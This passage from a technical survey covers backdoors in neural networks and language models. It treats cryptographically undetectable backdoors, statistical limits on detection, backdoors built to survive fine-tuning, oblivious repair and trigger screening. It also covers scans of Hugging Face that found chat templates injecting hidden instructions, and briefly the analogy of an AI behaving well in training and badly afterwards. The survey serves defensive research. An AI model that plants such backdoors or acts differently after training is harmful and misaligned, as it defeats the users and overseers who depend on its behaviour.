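The second theorem covers detectors that have the weights, but it applies to far fewer models. One of them is the random Fourier feature model, a network with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Its answer to an input x is

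h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed training data and procedure, except that he draws the vectors gᵢ from a different source. These vectors look like random noise but have a regularity along one secret direction. Adding a certain vector in that direction to any input reverses the sign of nearly every cosine, and so reverses the answer.

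To prove that nobody can detect this, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to turn a working detector into a solution to a different problem. Suppose someone has a batch of vectors and wants to know whether they are pure noise or noise with a hidden regularity. With a backdoor detector, they could proceed as follows:

1. Use the vectors as the hidden layer of a network.
2. Train the last layer in the usual way, on any data.
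3. Give the finished network to the detector.
4. If the detector answers "poisoned", conclude that the vectors have a hidden regularity. If it answers "clean", conclude that they are pure noise.

The first two steps are identical to the honest procedure if the vectors are pure noise, and to the dishonest one if the vectors have a hidden regularity. Any advantage the detector has at finding backdoors is therefore an equal advantage at finding the regularity. Earlier work had shown that finding the regularity is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. This is easy in two dimensions, but researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do it in many dimensions, even on a quantum computer. Cryptographers have based new encryption standards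 on this belief.

The result holds even if the detector also has the training data and the random numbers used in training. A bank could demand proof that the company ran the right procedure on the right data and still receive a poisoned model, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from. The proof also limits what anyone can certify about a classifier's robustness. If an ideal version of this training procedure produced classifiers that no small change to the input could fool, an attacker could produce one that can be fooled on every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust ones.

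How much the attacker gains is less clear. Even honestly trained networks usually have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to produce a wrong answer without any backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that for the random Fourier feature model, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker does with it, so the attacker may not have needed the undetectable backdoor. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because the attacker adds the same vector to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find the vector and reuse it.

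The proof does not cover the models that people usually download, in which training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar theorem for networks with one random layer of ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, but these networks are also far from modern ones. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to modern image classifiers, but only conjectures that detection is infeasible there. It also notes that even the ReLU theorem allows detectors a small advantage that is not negligible. The theorems describe what happens as n grows, so they do not give the size at which a backdoor in a particular network becomes undetectable.

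### Obfuscated networks and language models

A signature backdoor would be white-box undetectable if the attacker could hide the part that checks signatures. One way to hide it is obfuscation, which turns a program into another that does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The strongest relevant form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of equal size behave identically on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

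*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* extends this to neural networks by converting a network into a circuit of logical operations and back. The honest procedure here is to train a network by any method and then obfuscate it before release, as a company might to protect trade secrets or private training data. The researchers proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, every such procedure has a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

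The theorem applies to any training method, but only if the clean models are obfuscated too. This restriction is severe, because Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as inefficient and far from practical, and the theorem does not cover someone who downloads an ordinary network. If a repository contained an obfuscated network among ordinary ones, its unusual form would be a reason to reject it, whether or not it had a backdoor.

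The language-model version also requires a suitable method of steganography, which hides a message in the choice of ordinary-looking words. The researchers assume that such a method exists. They need it because an attacker can put a signature into the last digits of a loan application or the faintest shades of an image, but text has no comparable place for one.

| Honest models that the backdoor imitates | Strongest detector covered by the proof | Can an observer copy the trigger? | Assumption |
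|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Can run the model | No | One-way functions exist |
| One random cosine layer | Has all the weights | Yes | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| One random ReLU layer | Has all the weights, but may gain a small advantage | Yes | Finding certain hidden patterns in random data is hard |
| Any network, obfuscated after training | Has all the weights | No | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

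### What an attacker cannot hide with poisoned data alone

In every row of the table, the attacker controls the random numbers or writes parts of the model directly. Most of the poisoned models in the earlier experiments came from a simpler attack, poisoning the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether backdoors made that way can be protected from detection in the same way.

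Kaneko considers the rule that decides whether an input contains a trigger. For the stop sign, the rule is "there is a yellow square on it", but it could be any function of the input, including one that depends on a secret key. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples, the model has to learn it from those examples. A defender with the same number of examples, each marked as triggered or not, could run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

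Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each dependent on a secret key. Attack success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together when the key was simple. Both stayed at chance level when the key was chosen to make learning the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

This removes one worry about poisoned data but does not solve the downloader's problem. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has triggered examples, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. Kaneko writes that the results concern reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who uses the secret key to design the training inputs themselves.

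### When clean and poisoned models overlap

The cryptographic proofs apply only to detectors with limited computing power. In the 2022 constructions, a detector with unlimited time could find the hidden regularity or forge a signature. But if Train and Backdoor often produce the same models, no amount of computing can determine from such a model which procedure made it.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how little two distributions overlap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If a detector receives a clean or a poisoned model with equal probability, then

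lowest possible risk = ½ − ½ × TV(clean models, poisoned models)

For example, suppose that 10% of clean models and 70% of poisoned ones have an unusually large weight, and that the two groups do not otherwise differ. The distance is 0.6, and the lowest possible risk is 0.2. A detector achieves that risk by flagging every model with such a weight.

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for which this distance is small. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed, and compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m. The distance is on the order of √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If those factors equaled 1, a layer that compressed 10,000 numbers into 100 would give a distance of 0.1, and no detector could have a risk below 0.45. This part of the theorem does not assume that any computational problem is hard.

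Unlike the others, their backdoor lets the attacker change an input greatly while the model's output stays almost the same. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, they altered a picture of an ankle boot in this way. The network's outputs for the original and altered pictures were much closer together than its outputs for the original and a picture of another ankle boot. An attacker could use this to make a system fail to detect a change, but not to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The theorem also requires that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, which standard training does not guarantee.

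Pichler and colleagues applied the statistical approach to ordinary data poisoning. Let P₀ be the distribution of clean training examples, P_b that of the attacker's examples, N the number of training examples and γ the share that the attacker replaces. Even a detector that knows both distributions and sees the whole training set has

risk ≥ ½ − ½ × γ × N × TV(P₀, P_b)

With 1,000 examples, of which 1% are poisoned, and a distance of 0.01 between the distributions, the risk is at least 0.45. For a visible trigger such as a yellow square with a wrong label, the distance is close to 1, which makes the lower bound negative, so the formula sets no limit. A downloader has much less information than this detector, so they can never do better than it.

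In practice the defender does not know P_b. Pichler and colleagues asked whether one detector could work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that are far apart. They proved that if there are infinitely many possible training examples, every detector does no better than guessing on some pair. If the number of possible examples is finite, a detector can be reliable for every pair only when the training set is large enough. They calculated that, for a risk of 0.1 when the distance is at least 0.999, a detector would need at least 10^3697 training images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, and about 10 training examples for a small table of flower measurements.

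A simple case shows where such numbers come from. Suppose clean images are random arrangements of pixels, and the attacker draws images from a secret list of 0.1% of all possible arrangements. The two distributions are 0.999 apart. But to someone without the list, the attacker's images also look like random arrangements until the training set is large enough to contain the same image twice.

Neither distribution in this example resembles photographs. Pichler and colleagues' theorem is about a detector that must handle every kind of data and every attack, which is much more than a buyer of a traffic-sign classifier needs. Under the theorem, each detector has an attack that defeats it, but another detector may catch that attack. In Goldwasser and colleagues' cryptographic white-box theorem, by contrast, one backdoor defeats all efficient detectors.

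Pichler and colleagues give an example with artificial data in which the detector reduces each training example to a single number and checks whether those numbers are distributed as they would be in clean data. An attacker who knows how the detector computes the number can move the examples in a direction that leaves the distribution of these numbers unchanged. In their test, the attacker replaced about half of 150 examples with mislabeled ones, and the detector did not flag the change. They conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attack or the data, but say that detectors can still work in specific cases.

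### How different the poisoned task is

Some backdoors should be easier to detect than others, and a theorem in the TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues tries to explain why. It comes from Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*. They describe a task as a distribution over inputs and their answers. The clean model learns one task, and the poisoned model learns another in which triggered inputs are more common and have the attacker's answer. The theorem gives limits for the total variation distance d between the two tasks:

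(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) × Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) × Pr(B)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- B is the set of ordinary inputs on which the attacker wants the trigger to work, and Pr(B) is their share of ordinary data.
- β is the number of triggered examples in the poisoned task for each ordinary example in B.
- κ is how many times rarer the triggered inputs are than the inputs in B in ordinary data.
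- Δ is, roughly, how much the two tasks' answers to triggered inputs differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
- Z = 1 − Pr(B)/κ + β × Pr(B) makes the probabilities in the poisoned task add up to 1.

The theorem holds when κ × β is at least 1, which means triggered inputs are at least as common in the poisoned task as in ordinary data.

Suppose 30% of the photographs show stop signs, and the attacker adds one triggered photograph for every ten stop-sign photographs, so β is 0.1. If stop signs with a yellow square are 1,000 times rarer than stop signs without one, the distance is about 0.029 whatever the value of Δ. If the trigger is common, such as a shadow, and κ is only 10, the distance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.03, and the attacker can bring the tasks closer together by reducing Δ.

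This need not make the trigger less effective, because a classifier outputs only its highest-scoring class. The attacker can choose a trigger that makes a clean model score the right answer and the target almost equally, then train the poisoned model to score the target slightly higher. Tang and colleagues compared an attack of this kind, which they designed, with a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, with β at 0.1 for both. Both attacks succeeded more than 99.8% of the time. The BadNets attack had 98% of the greatest distance possible for that β, and theirs had 37%. They estimated that images with the BadNets trigger were about 400 times rarer in ordinary data than the original images, and that images with their own trigger were about 20 times rarer.

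Reese and colleagues add two practical factors that increase the distance. A trigger that still works when someone changes it slightly affects more inputs, and careless training can change the model's answers to inputs without a trigger. An attacker who wants to avoid detection should therefore prefer a precise trigger and a model with few side effects.

The theorem sets no limit on any detector's error. Tang and colleagues report that, in experiments with six detectors, backdoors with a smaller distance were harder to detect. Reese and colleagues write that the distance determines detectability, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves. A detector examines a model's weights or outputs, and two models can perform the same task with very different weights. Khilar's detector, for instance, still found the trigger in a model whose backdoor no longer worked.

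### Backdoors that survive further training

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that further training on clean data can also fail to remove a backdoor that users cannot detect. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the model's error. Clean data contain no valid signatures, so the part of the network that checks for them always outputs "no", and a tiny change to one of its weights does not alter that output. In most natural versions of the signature backdoor, gradient descent therefore leaves these weights unchanged, however long the user trains the model.

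They also proved that an attacker can protect an entire network in this way. The new network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote of their answers. A small change to any single weight can affect at most one copy, so the majority answer stays the same. Every adjustment is then exactly zero, whatever data or measure of error the user chooses. The new network computes the same function as the original and is only one layer deeper, though about three times as large. In practice a user would soon notice that the model could not learn a new task either. A signature backdoor is harder to notice, since only the checking part stays fixed and the rest of the model learns normally.

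Several of the repairs, including fine-tuning, NAD and Selective Amnesia, rely on gradient descent with clean data, so their success against ordinary backdoors is no evidence that they would work against this one. Pruning might do better. The neuron that activates on a valid signature stays inactive on clean inputs, so fine-pruning would delete it early unless the attacker had disguised it. The persistence proof covers neither pruning nor the white-box undetectable backdoors of 2022. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether an attacker can make those backdoors survive further training. They also studied a defence that adds random noise to the inputs without changing the weights.

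## Proofs that repair can work without detection

The 2022 proofs show that some backdoors are impossible to find, but they leave open whether those backdoors can be removed anyway. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that for certain kinds of task, a defender can remove any backdoor without finding out whether there is one. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2022 proofs. The paper compares this defense to washing one's hands, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir, another co-author of those proofs. Washing removes germs that people can't see and does no harm if there are none.

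In their main example, a tax authority buys a model that picks out fraudulent tax returns. The model is right 90% of the time. But as in the bank example, the supplier sells small changes to a return that reverse the model's decision, such as writing "E 64th St." for "East 64th Street" in the address. The tax authority can't find the bad inputs, but it can measure the model's average accuracy. The repair relies on that accuracy to correct the answers the supplier has corrupted.

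### Averaging over nearby inputs

An older defence that also skips detection is randomised smoothing, the noise-based method that the 2022 paper studied. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If M is the model and ε is noise of strength σ, then

smoothed answer at x = the y for which Pr[M(x + ε) = y] is largest

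Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, gives a theorem from 2019 about this method for two-class models. If a share p of the noisy copies get the winning answer, the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

The theorem holds for every model, including a poisoned one, but it guarantees only that the answer is stable. An attacker who wants one particular tax return approved can corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs around it. The noisy copies then get the attacker's answer too, and the smoothed model gives that answer with a large R. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this doesn't noticeably lower the model's average accuracy, because the neighbourhood of one input is a very small share of all inputs.

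### Correcting a program with random questions

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore query the model at random inputs, most of them far from the one in question. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P should add and subtract modulo n, which means keeping only the remainder after division by n, but it gives wrong results on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u between 0 and n − 1 and computes

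C(x, +, y) = P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) )

Because u cancels out, the result is x + y if all three calls are correct. With n = 100, x = 37 and y = 85, the right answer is 22. If u is 50, the calls are 37 + 50 = 87, 85 − 50 = 35 and 87 + 35 = 22.

Each call fails about 15% of the time, so a round of three fails at most about 45% of the time. That is only slightly better than a coin toss, but the defender can repeat the round with new values of u and take the majority answer. At a failure rate of 45%, the majority of 541 rounds is wrong about 1% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 rounds less than 0.1%.

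Now suppose that P is correct everywhere except on 37 + 85, where an attacker has made it always return 99. When computing this sum, the corrected program calls P on 37 + 85 only if u is 85 or 0, which happens in 2% of rounds. The majority answer from 11 rounds is therefore wrong less than once in ten million times. The defender does not need to know which sum the attacker changed, or whether anyone changed one.

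This example still depends on the errors being few or scattered. An attacker who corrupts every sum that starts with 37 changes only 100 of the 20,000 possible calls, but makes the first call of every round wrong. The defender can withstand such an attacker only if each query looks like a random draw from all possible inputs. The attacker then can't corrupt many of the queries without corrupting a large share of all inputs, and the defender would notice the drop in the model's average accuracy.

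Vafa describes a case that meets this condition. The true task is a polynomial f of degree d in several variables, again with arithmetic modulo some number (here a large prime). To find the value at an input x*, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random direction b and consider the line ℓ(t) = x* + b · t.
2. Ask the model for its answers at ℓ(1), ℓ(2), …, ℓ(d + 1).
3. Fit a polynomial of degree d in the single variable t to these answers.
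4. Read off its value at t = 0, which is f(x*) if all the answers were correct.

Each point in step 2, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs, the chance that all d + 1 answers are correct is at least two thirds. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer raises the chance of a correct result. For a polynomial of degree 2, the model may be wrong on up to one input in nine. The attacker may choose both x* and the inputs on which the model is wrong.

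### What counts as a repaired model

Removing a backdoor needs a definition that doesn't mention the trigger, since the defender may never learn it. Goldwasser and colleagues first define a backdoor very broadly, as any way of choosing, from all the models that are accurate enough, one that suits the attacker. They then require the repair to make that choice irrelevant. For each task, there must be an ideal distribution of clean models that depends on the task but not on the supplied model. If G is the distribution of repaired models when the defender starts from a model f, then for every f with an error of at most ε₀,

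distance between G and the ideal distribution ≤ a negligible amount

error of the repaired model ≤ ε₁, except with negligible probability

Repairing a poisoned model therefore gives essentially the same result as repairing a clean one. The distance can be the total variation distance from the previous section. For models that predict numbers, a weaker version requires each repaired prediction to be within a fixed margin of the ideal one.

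The only condition on the supplied model is its accuracy, which the defender can measure with clean labelled examples. In the repair experiments, a user without the trigger could not check whether the repair had worked. Here the user does not need that check if the task is of a kind the proof covers, because the proof shows that the repair works.

The definition does not promise a correct answer on every input, because the ideal models make ordinary mistakes and may have adversarial examples. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study the separate problem of adversarial examples in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*. They show that when the attacker has quadratically more computing power than the defender, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools a whole class of defenders.

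### Repairing the whole model

A global repair produces a complete new model. Goldwasser and colleagues give one for tasks in which the input is a list of yes-or-no features, written as +1 and −1. Every function of such features is a weighted sum of products:

f(x) = Σ_S w_S · χ_S(x)

Here S runs over all sets of features, and χ_S(x) is the product of the features in S. A function is Fourier-heavy, with threshold τ, if every weight w_S is either zero or at least τ in size. Examples include functions that depend on only a few features and shallow decision trees, which reach an answer after a few yes-or-no questions. The repair has three steps:

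1. Query the suspect model at chosen inputs and list the products that have large weights in it, using a search algorithm that Goldreich and Levin published in 1989.
2. Estimate the weight of each listed product from clean labelled examples, as the average of the label times the product.
3. Return the weighted sum of the listed products as the new model.

The suspect model affects only the list, and the attacker can't change the list without making the model too inaccurate. Suppose τ is 0.3. The theorem requires the suspect model's average squared error to be at most (τ/6)², or 0.0025, and some Fourier-heavy function must fit the true labels equally well. Each weight in the suspect model is therefore within 0.1 of its counterpart in that function. Weights of 0.3 or more in the function are at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and weights of zero are at most 0.1. The search includes every weight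 of at least 0.2 and none below 0.15, so it returns the same list whatever the attacker did.

These conditions are demanding. For a classifier with two answers, the error rate must be at most (τ/12)². No weight can exceed 1, so the model must be more than 99% accurate even in the easiest case. The tax model, which is 90% accurate, would not qualify. The theorem also assumes that every combination of features is equally likely, which is not true of tax returns.

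The researchers' best example of repair being faster than learning is a decision tree whose depth is the logarithm of the number of features, n. The known method for learning such trees from random examples takes time that grows roughly as n to the power log n, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. The repair takes polynomial time. But the weights can be as small as 2/n, so with 1,000 features the repair works only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about one input in 36 million.

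### Correcting one answer at a time

A local repair takes a single input x* and returns the answer that a clean model would give for it. Goldwasser and colleagues have one for tasks in which the answer is a number that depends linearly on n features. A price that rises by a fixed amount per square metre is a simple case. The defender picks a random input x, then a second input x′ on the line that runs from x* through x, and extends the model's two predictions back along the line to x*. If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*, the estimate is

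(1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(x′), with λ = r / (r − r′)

The defender repeats this and takes the median, so a minority of corrupted predictions has little effect.

The difficult part is choosing x′ so that it also looks like a random input. Picking it evenly along the line doesn't work, because in many dimensions nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, half the volume of a ball of radius 1 is more than 0.993 from the centre. The researchers' sampling method therefore strongly favours points far from x*.

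As a result, the two points are often far from x* but close to each other, which magnifies errors. Suppose they are at distances 0.98 and 0.99, and the correct predictions there are 298 and 299. The line through them gives 200 at x*. If the second prediction is 300 instead, the line gives 102. To guarantee an answer within δ at x*, the theorem requires predictions within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs. With n = 100 features, getting a price correct to within £1,000 requires predictions that are nearly always correct to within 50p. The attacker can still choose the answer within that £1,000 margin. A second version prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, but it needs clean labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless.

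The basic method needs no labelled examples for the correction itself, and the number of queries does not grow with n. Learning a linear rule afresh takes a number of examples roughly proportional to n. The saving is small, because a few hundred examples might be enough to fit a linear model with 100 features, and few people would instead buy one from a supplier they distrust. The saving is larger for polynomials of degree d, where the number of examples needed to learn afresh grows as n raised to a power proportional to d. The repair needs d + 1 queries per round, as in Vafa's example, but with real numbers it magnifies errors by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d. For 100 features and degree 2, that factor is 160,000, ignoring constants.

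### Why the true task needs structure

All of these repairs use a known relation between the answer at one input and the answers at other random inputs. The relation comes from the true task, so the defender has to know what kind of task it is. If each input's label came from a separate coin toss, the answers at other inputs would give no information about the answer at x*. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for such a task, ordinary learning from a number of examples proportional to k + q could replace any repair that uses k examples and q queries.

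They also use a 2009 theorem by Feldman to show that no repair can be useful for every distribution of data. Unless the data have some special structure, learning by querying even a perfectly clean model is not much faster than learning from random examples. A repair is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model, because a defender with enough clean examples and computing power to train one can throw the suspect model away.

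The theorem applies to repairs that only run the model. The researchers leave open whether a repair that also examines the weights could do better. For the traffic-sign detector, however, the main obstacle is that nobody has a formula for working out what one photograph shows from the labels of other random photographs.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, also accept that a defender may be unable to tell whether a model is poisoned. Their defender gets one more piece of information, a particular input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. In the terms used earlier, this is screening inputs at run time. They describe it as a game:

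1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

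Defence is possible because the trigger in step 2 is random. If the attacker could choose it, there would be no difference in principle between the clean and backdoored functions, and the defender could do no better than guess.

One defence needs no clean labels. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the given function, learns a new function from the sample, and runs the new function on the suspicious input. A small sample will probably miss the few inputs on which f* differs from f, so the new function is likely to give the clean answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the new functions give a different answer from the given one.

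How well a defender can do depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of winning the game is

max( ½, 1 − c · VC · ε )

where c stands for a factor that stays between fixed limits. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000. By the researchers' calculation, samples of about 2,000 inputs and enough votes give the defender an error rate of at most about 1.5%.

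Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with limited computing time can efficiently recognise triggers in any efficiently learnable class of functions. Small decision trees allow an even faster defence if all inputs are equally likely. Only about one input in a million follows any given path of 20 yes-or-no questions, so an attacker who may change the tree's output on very few inputs has to put the trigger at the end of such a long path. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs go that deep, so the defender can flag them all. This takes one run of the tree and no learning.

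If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient method of run-time screening works for general programs of polynomial size. An attacker can change a program at one random input so that no efficient defender, even when given the program and that input, can tell whether the program was changed there noticeably better than by guessing. The impossibility result for obfuscated networks rests on the same assumptions.

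The two groups make almost opposite assumptions about what the attacker controls:

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True task | Nature sets it, and labels may be noisy | The attacker chooses it, without noise |
| Input under attack | The attacker chooses it | Chance picks it |
| Defender's access | Can run the model | Has a complete description of the model |
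| Clean labels | Some repairs need them | None |
| Defender's goal | An answer that hardly depends on the attacker | A verdict on whether the input is the trigger |

The attacker in the traffic-sign example chose the yellow square, so that example fits the first column better. Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. They acknowledge that nobody would pick the trigger at random in that case either. They have more hope for defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the one for decision trees does.

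### Steps towards neural networks

Kaneko connects the game to language models. The negative result requires an attacker who can write the function directly, so Kaneko argues that it does not apply to backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned data.

In one of Kaneko's experiments, the backdoor was triggered only when the prompt contained every string in a set of 1 to 10. The defender used PICCOLO, the trigger search described earlier, to propose likely triggers, ran the poisoned model on them, and trained a second model to recognise which prompts set off the backdoor. With one or two strings, the second model needed no more examples than it would have if trained on the true labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. But the defender had to give PICCOLO the planted reply, "I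 HATE YOU", which someone downloading the model would not know.

The other approach mainly needs more tasks with a usable relation between answers. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for such relations, which mathematicians had derived by hand for over 40 years. The basic method found relations for 43 of 80 functions, including the first known one for the sigmoid, a curve that many neural networks use to turn a score into a probability. When language-model agents suggested which inputs to query, the total rose to 64. However, a relation for one component of a network does not provide one for the whole network, let alone for the task the network has learned.

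Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. In April 2026, Vafa, one of the four researchers, still listed as open questions how well the techniques work in practice and whether natural language has any structure of the kind they need.

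## What to do with a model whose status is unknown

Provable repairs do not yet cover the models that people download, and the detectors and repairs that apply to those models sometimes fail. A user with a model of unknown status can use it unchanged, repair it or reject it. The best choice depends partly on how common poisoned models are.

### What scans of public repositories have found

Researchers have scanned hundreds of thousands of public models, but mostly for malicious code rather than backdoors in the weights. Some model files can contain code as well as weights, and the code may run as soon as someone loads the file. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a scanner that loads each model, runs it on a made-up input such as a random image, and records its requests to the operating system. They scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded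 to three platforms between late March and early May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,600 of the models they scanned there. One opened a connection that let an attacker control the user's computer. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when the scanner found it.

An earlier scan, *Models Are Codes* (2024), found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face. Their code did similar things, such as stealing passwords or collecting information about the computer. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) defines a malicious model as one that performs dangerous operations, such as opening a network connection or running commands. By that definition, the stop-sign detector with the yellow-square backdoor is not malicious, because it only does arithmetic and outputs "speed limit".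 A random test image would not trigger the backdoor either, because it would not contain the square.

Attackers can also use the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before a language model reads it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a blog post that also presents a scanning tool, reports five malicious models among all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. This is one researcher's count and needs confirmation. In some of the models, a certain phrase in the user's message makes the template insert a hidden instruction to download and run a script. Like a backdoor, this attack has a trigger and a target behaviour, but it does not involve the weights. Inspecting or repairing the weights would therefore miss it, though replacing the template would remove it.

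There is much less evidence about the weights themselves. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors, run on models from public repositories, found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. They wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", but warned against treating this as a guarantee of safety. Most publicly known cases of poisoning are researchers' demonstrations, such as PoisonGPT, a tampered model offered under a name that people could mistake for a trusted one. Bulut describes another test, in which two large language models audited 103 public models that the testers had not altered. One auditor flagged two models. The other flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102.

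Nobody can turn such results into a rate, because nobody knows which of the scanned models were really poisoned. With malicious code, an investigator can run the suspicious part and see what it does. With weights, a flagged model may be a false alarm, and a model that passes may have a backdoor that the detector cannot find. Let π be the share of models that are poisoned, s the share of poisoned models that a detector flags, and f its false positive rate. Then

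share of models flagged = π · s + (1 − π) · f

π = (share of models flagged − f) / (s − f)

This gives π only if s and f are known precisely. The detector in Bulut's study flagged 40 of 47 poisoned models with one kind of backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones, so s is about 0.85 and f about 0.022. It would flag 2.19% of the models in a repository with no poisoned models, and 2.27% if 1 in 1,000 were poisoned. But the test included only 320 clean models, so the true f could be anywhere from about 1% to 4.5%, a range far wider than the difference the scan would have to measure. For real attacks, s is even less certain, because it depends on which backdoors attackers use.

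### How often an alarm is right

To illustrate how strongly an alarm indicates poisoning, suppose someone runs the same detector on 100,000 models and its measured rates hold for all of them. The table shows the results for two assumed shares of poisoned models.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are right | Chance that a model that passes is poisoned |
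|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 of 100 | 2,185 of 99,900 | 3.7% | 0.015% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,511 of 10,000 | 1,969 of 90,000 | 81% | 1.7% |

If 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, more than 96% of the detector's alarms are false, even though it flags only 2% of clean models. If 1 in 10 is poisoned, most of the same detector's alarms are right, because there are far fewer clean models for each poisoned one.

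A short way to do this calculation uses odds, the chance that a model is poisoned divided by the chance that it is clean:

odds after an alarm = odds before × s / f

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a model is backdoored by about 39, and a pass divides them by about 6.6. An alarm is therefore strong evidence, but if the odds were 1 to 999 before it, they are still only about 1 to 26 after it.

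If 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.085% for half of the alarms to be right. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, researchers would have to test it on about 3,500 clean models without a false alarm. None of the language-model detectors described earlier has been tested this way. Running a second detector on the flagged models would help only if it made different mistakes. If both detectors react to an unusual learning rate, for example, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

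Scanners for malicious code also raise false alarms. Ali and Case report that one earlier scanner was wrong about 84% of the models it flagged, because ordinary models also make some of the operating-system requests it treated as suspicious.

The measured rates may also not hold for models in circulation. Reese and colleagues tested image detectors from each of three TrojAI rounds on models from the other two. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly on the others, although some teams' later detectors generalized better. A separate analysis found that many detectors still worked when the architecture or dataset changed but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Models in a public repository come from many people who use different settings.

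### Repairing every model or only the flagged ones

Detectors make these mistakes, but Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, argue against skipping detection and repairing every model. Repair can make a clean model less accurate, especially when the defender has few clean examples, and the computation is wasted if there was no backdoor. They add that when a detector recovers the trigger and the target class, this information helps the repairer limit the damage.

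To support the argument, they applied five repairs to an image classifier they had trained on clean CIFAR-10 data. They also tested the repairs on classifiers poisoned using six types of trigger. For each type, one version of the attack made the classifier assign all triggered images to a single class, and another made it assign triggered images from each class to the next class. Before repair, the attacks succeeded between 82% and nearly 100% of the time.

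| Repair | Accuracy lost on the clean model (percentage points) | Attack success after repair, best to worst of the 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 18.8 | 2.6% to 47.0% |
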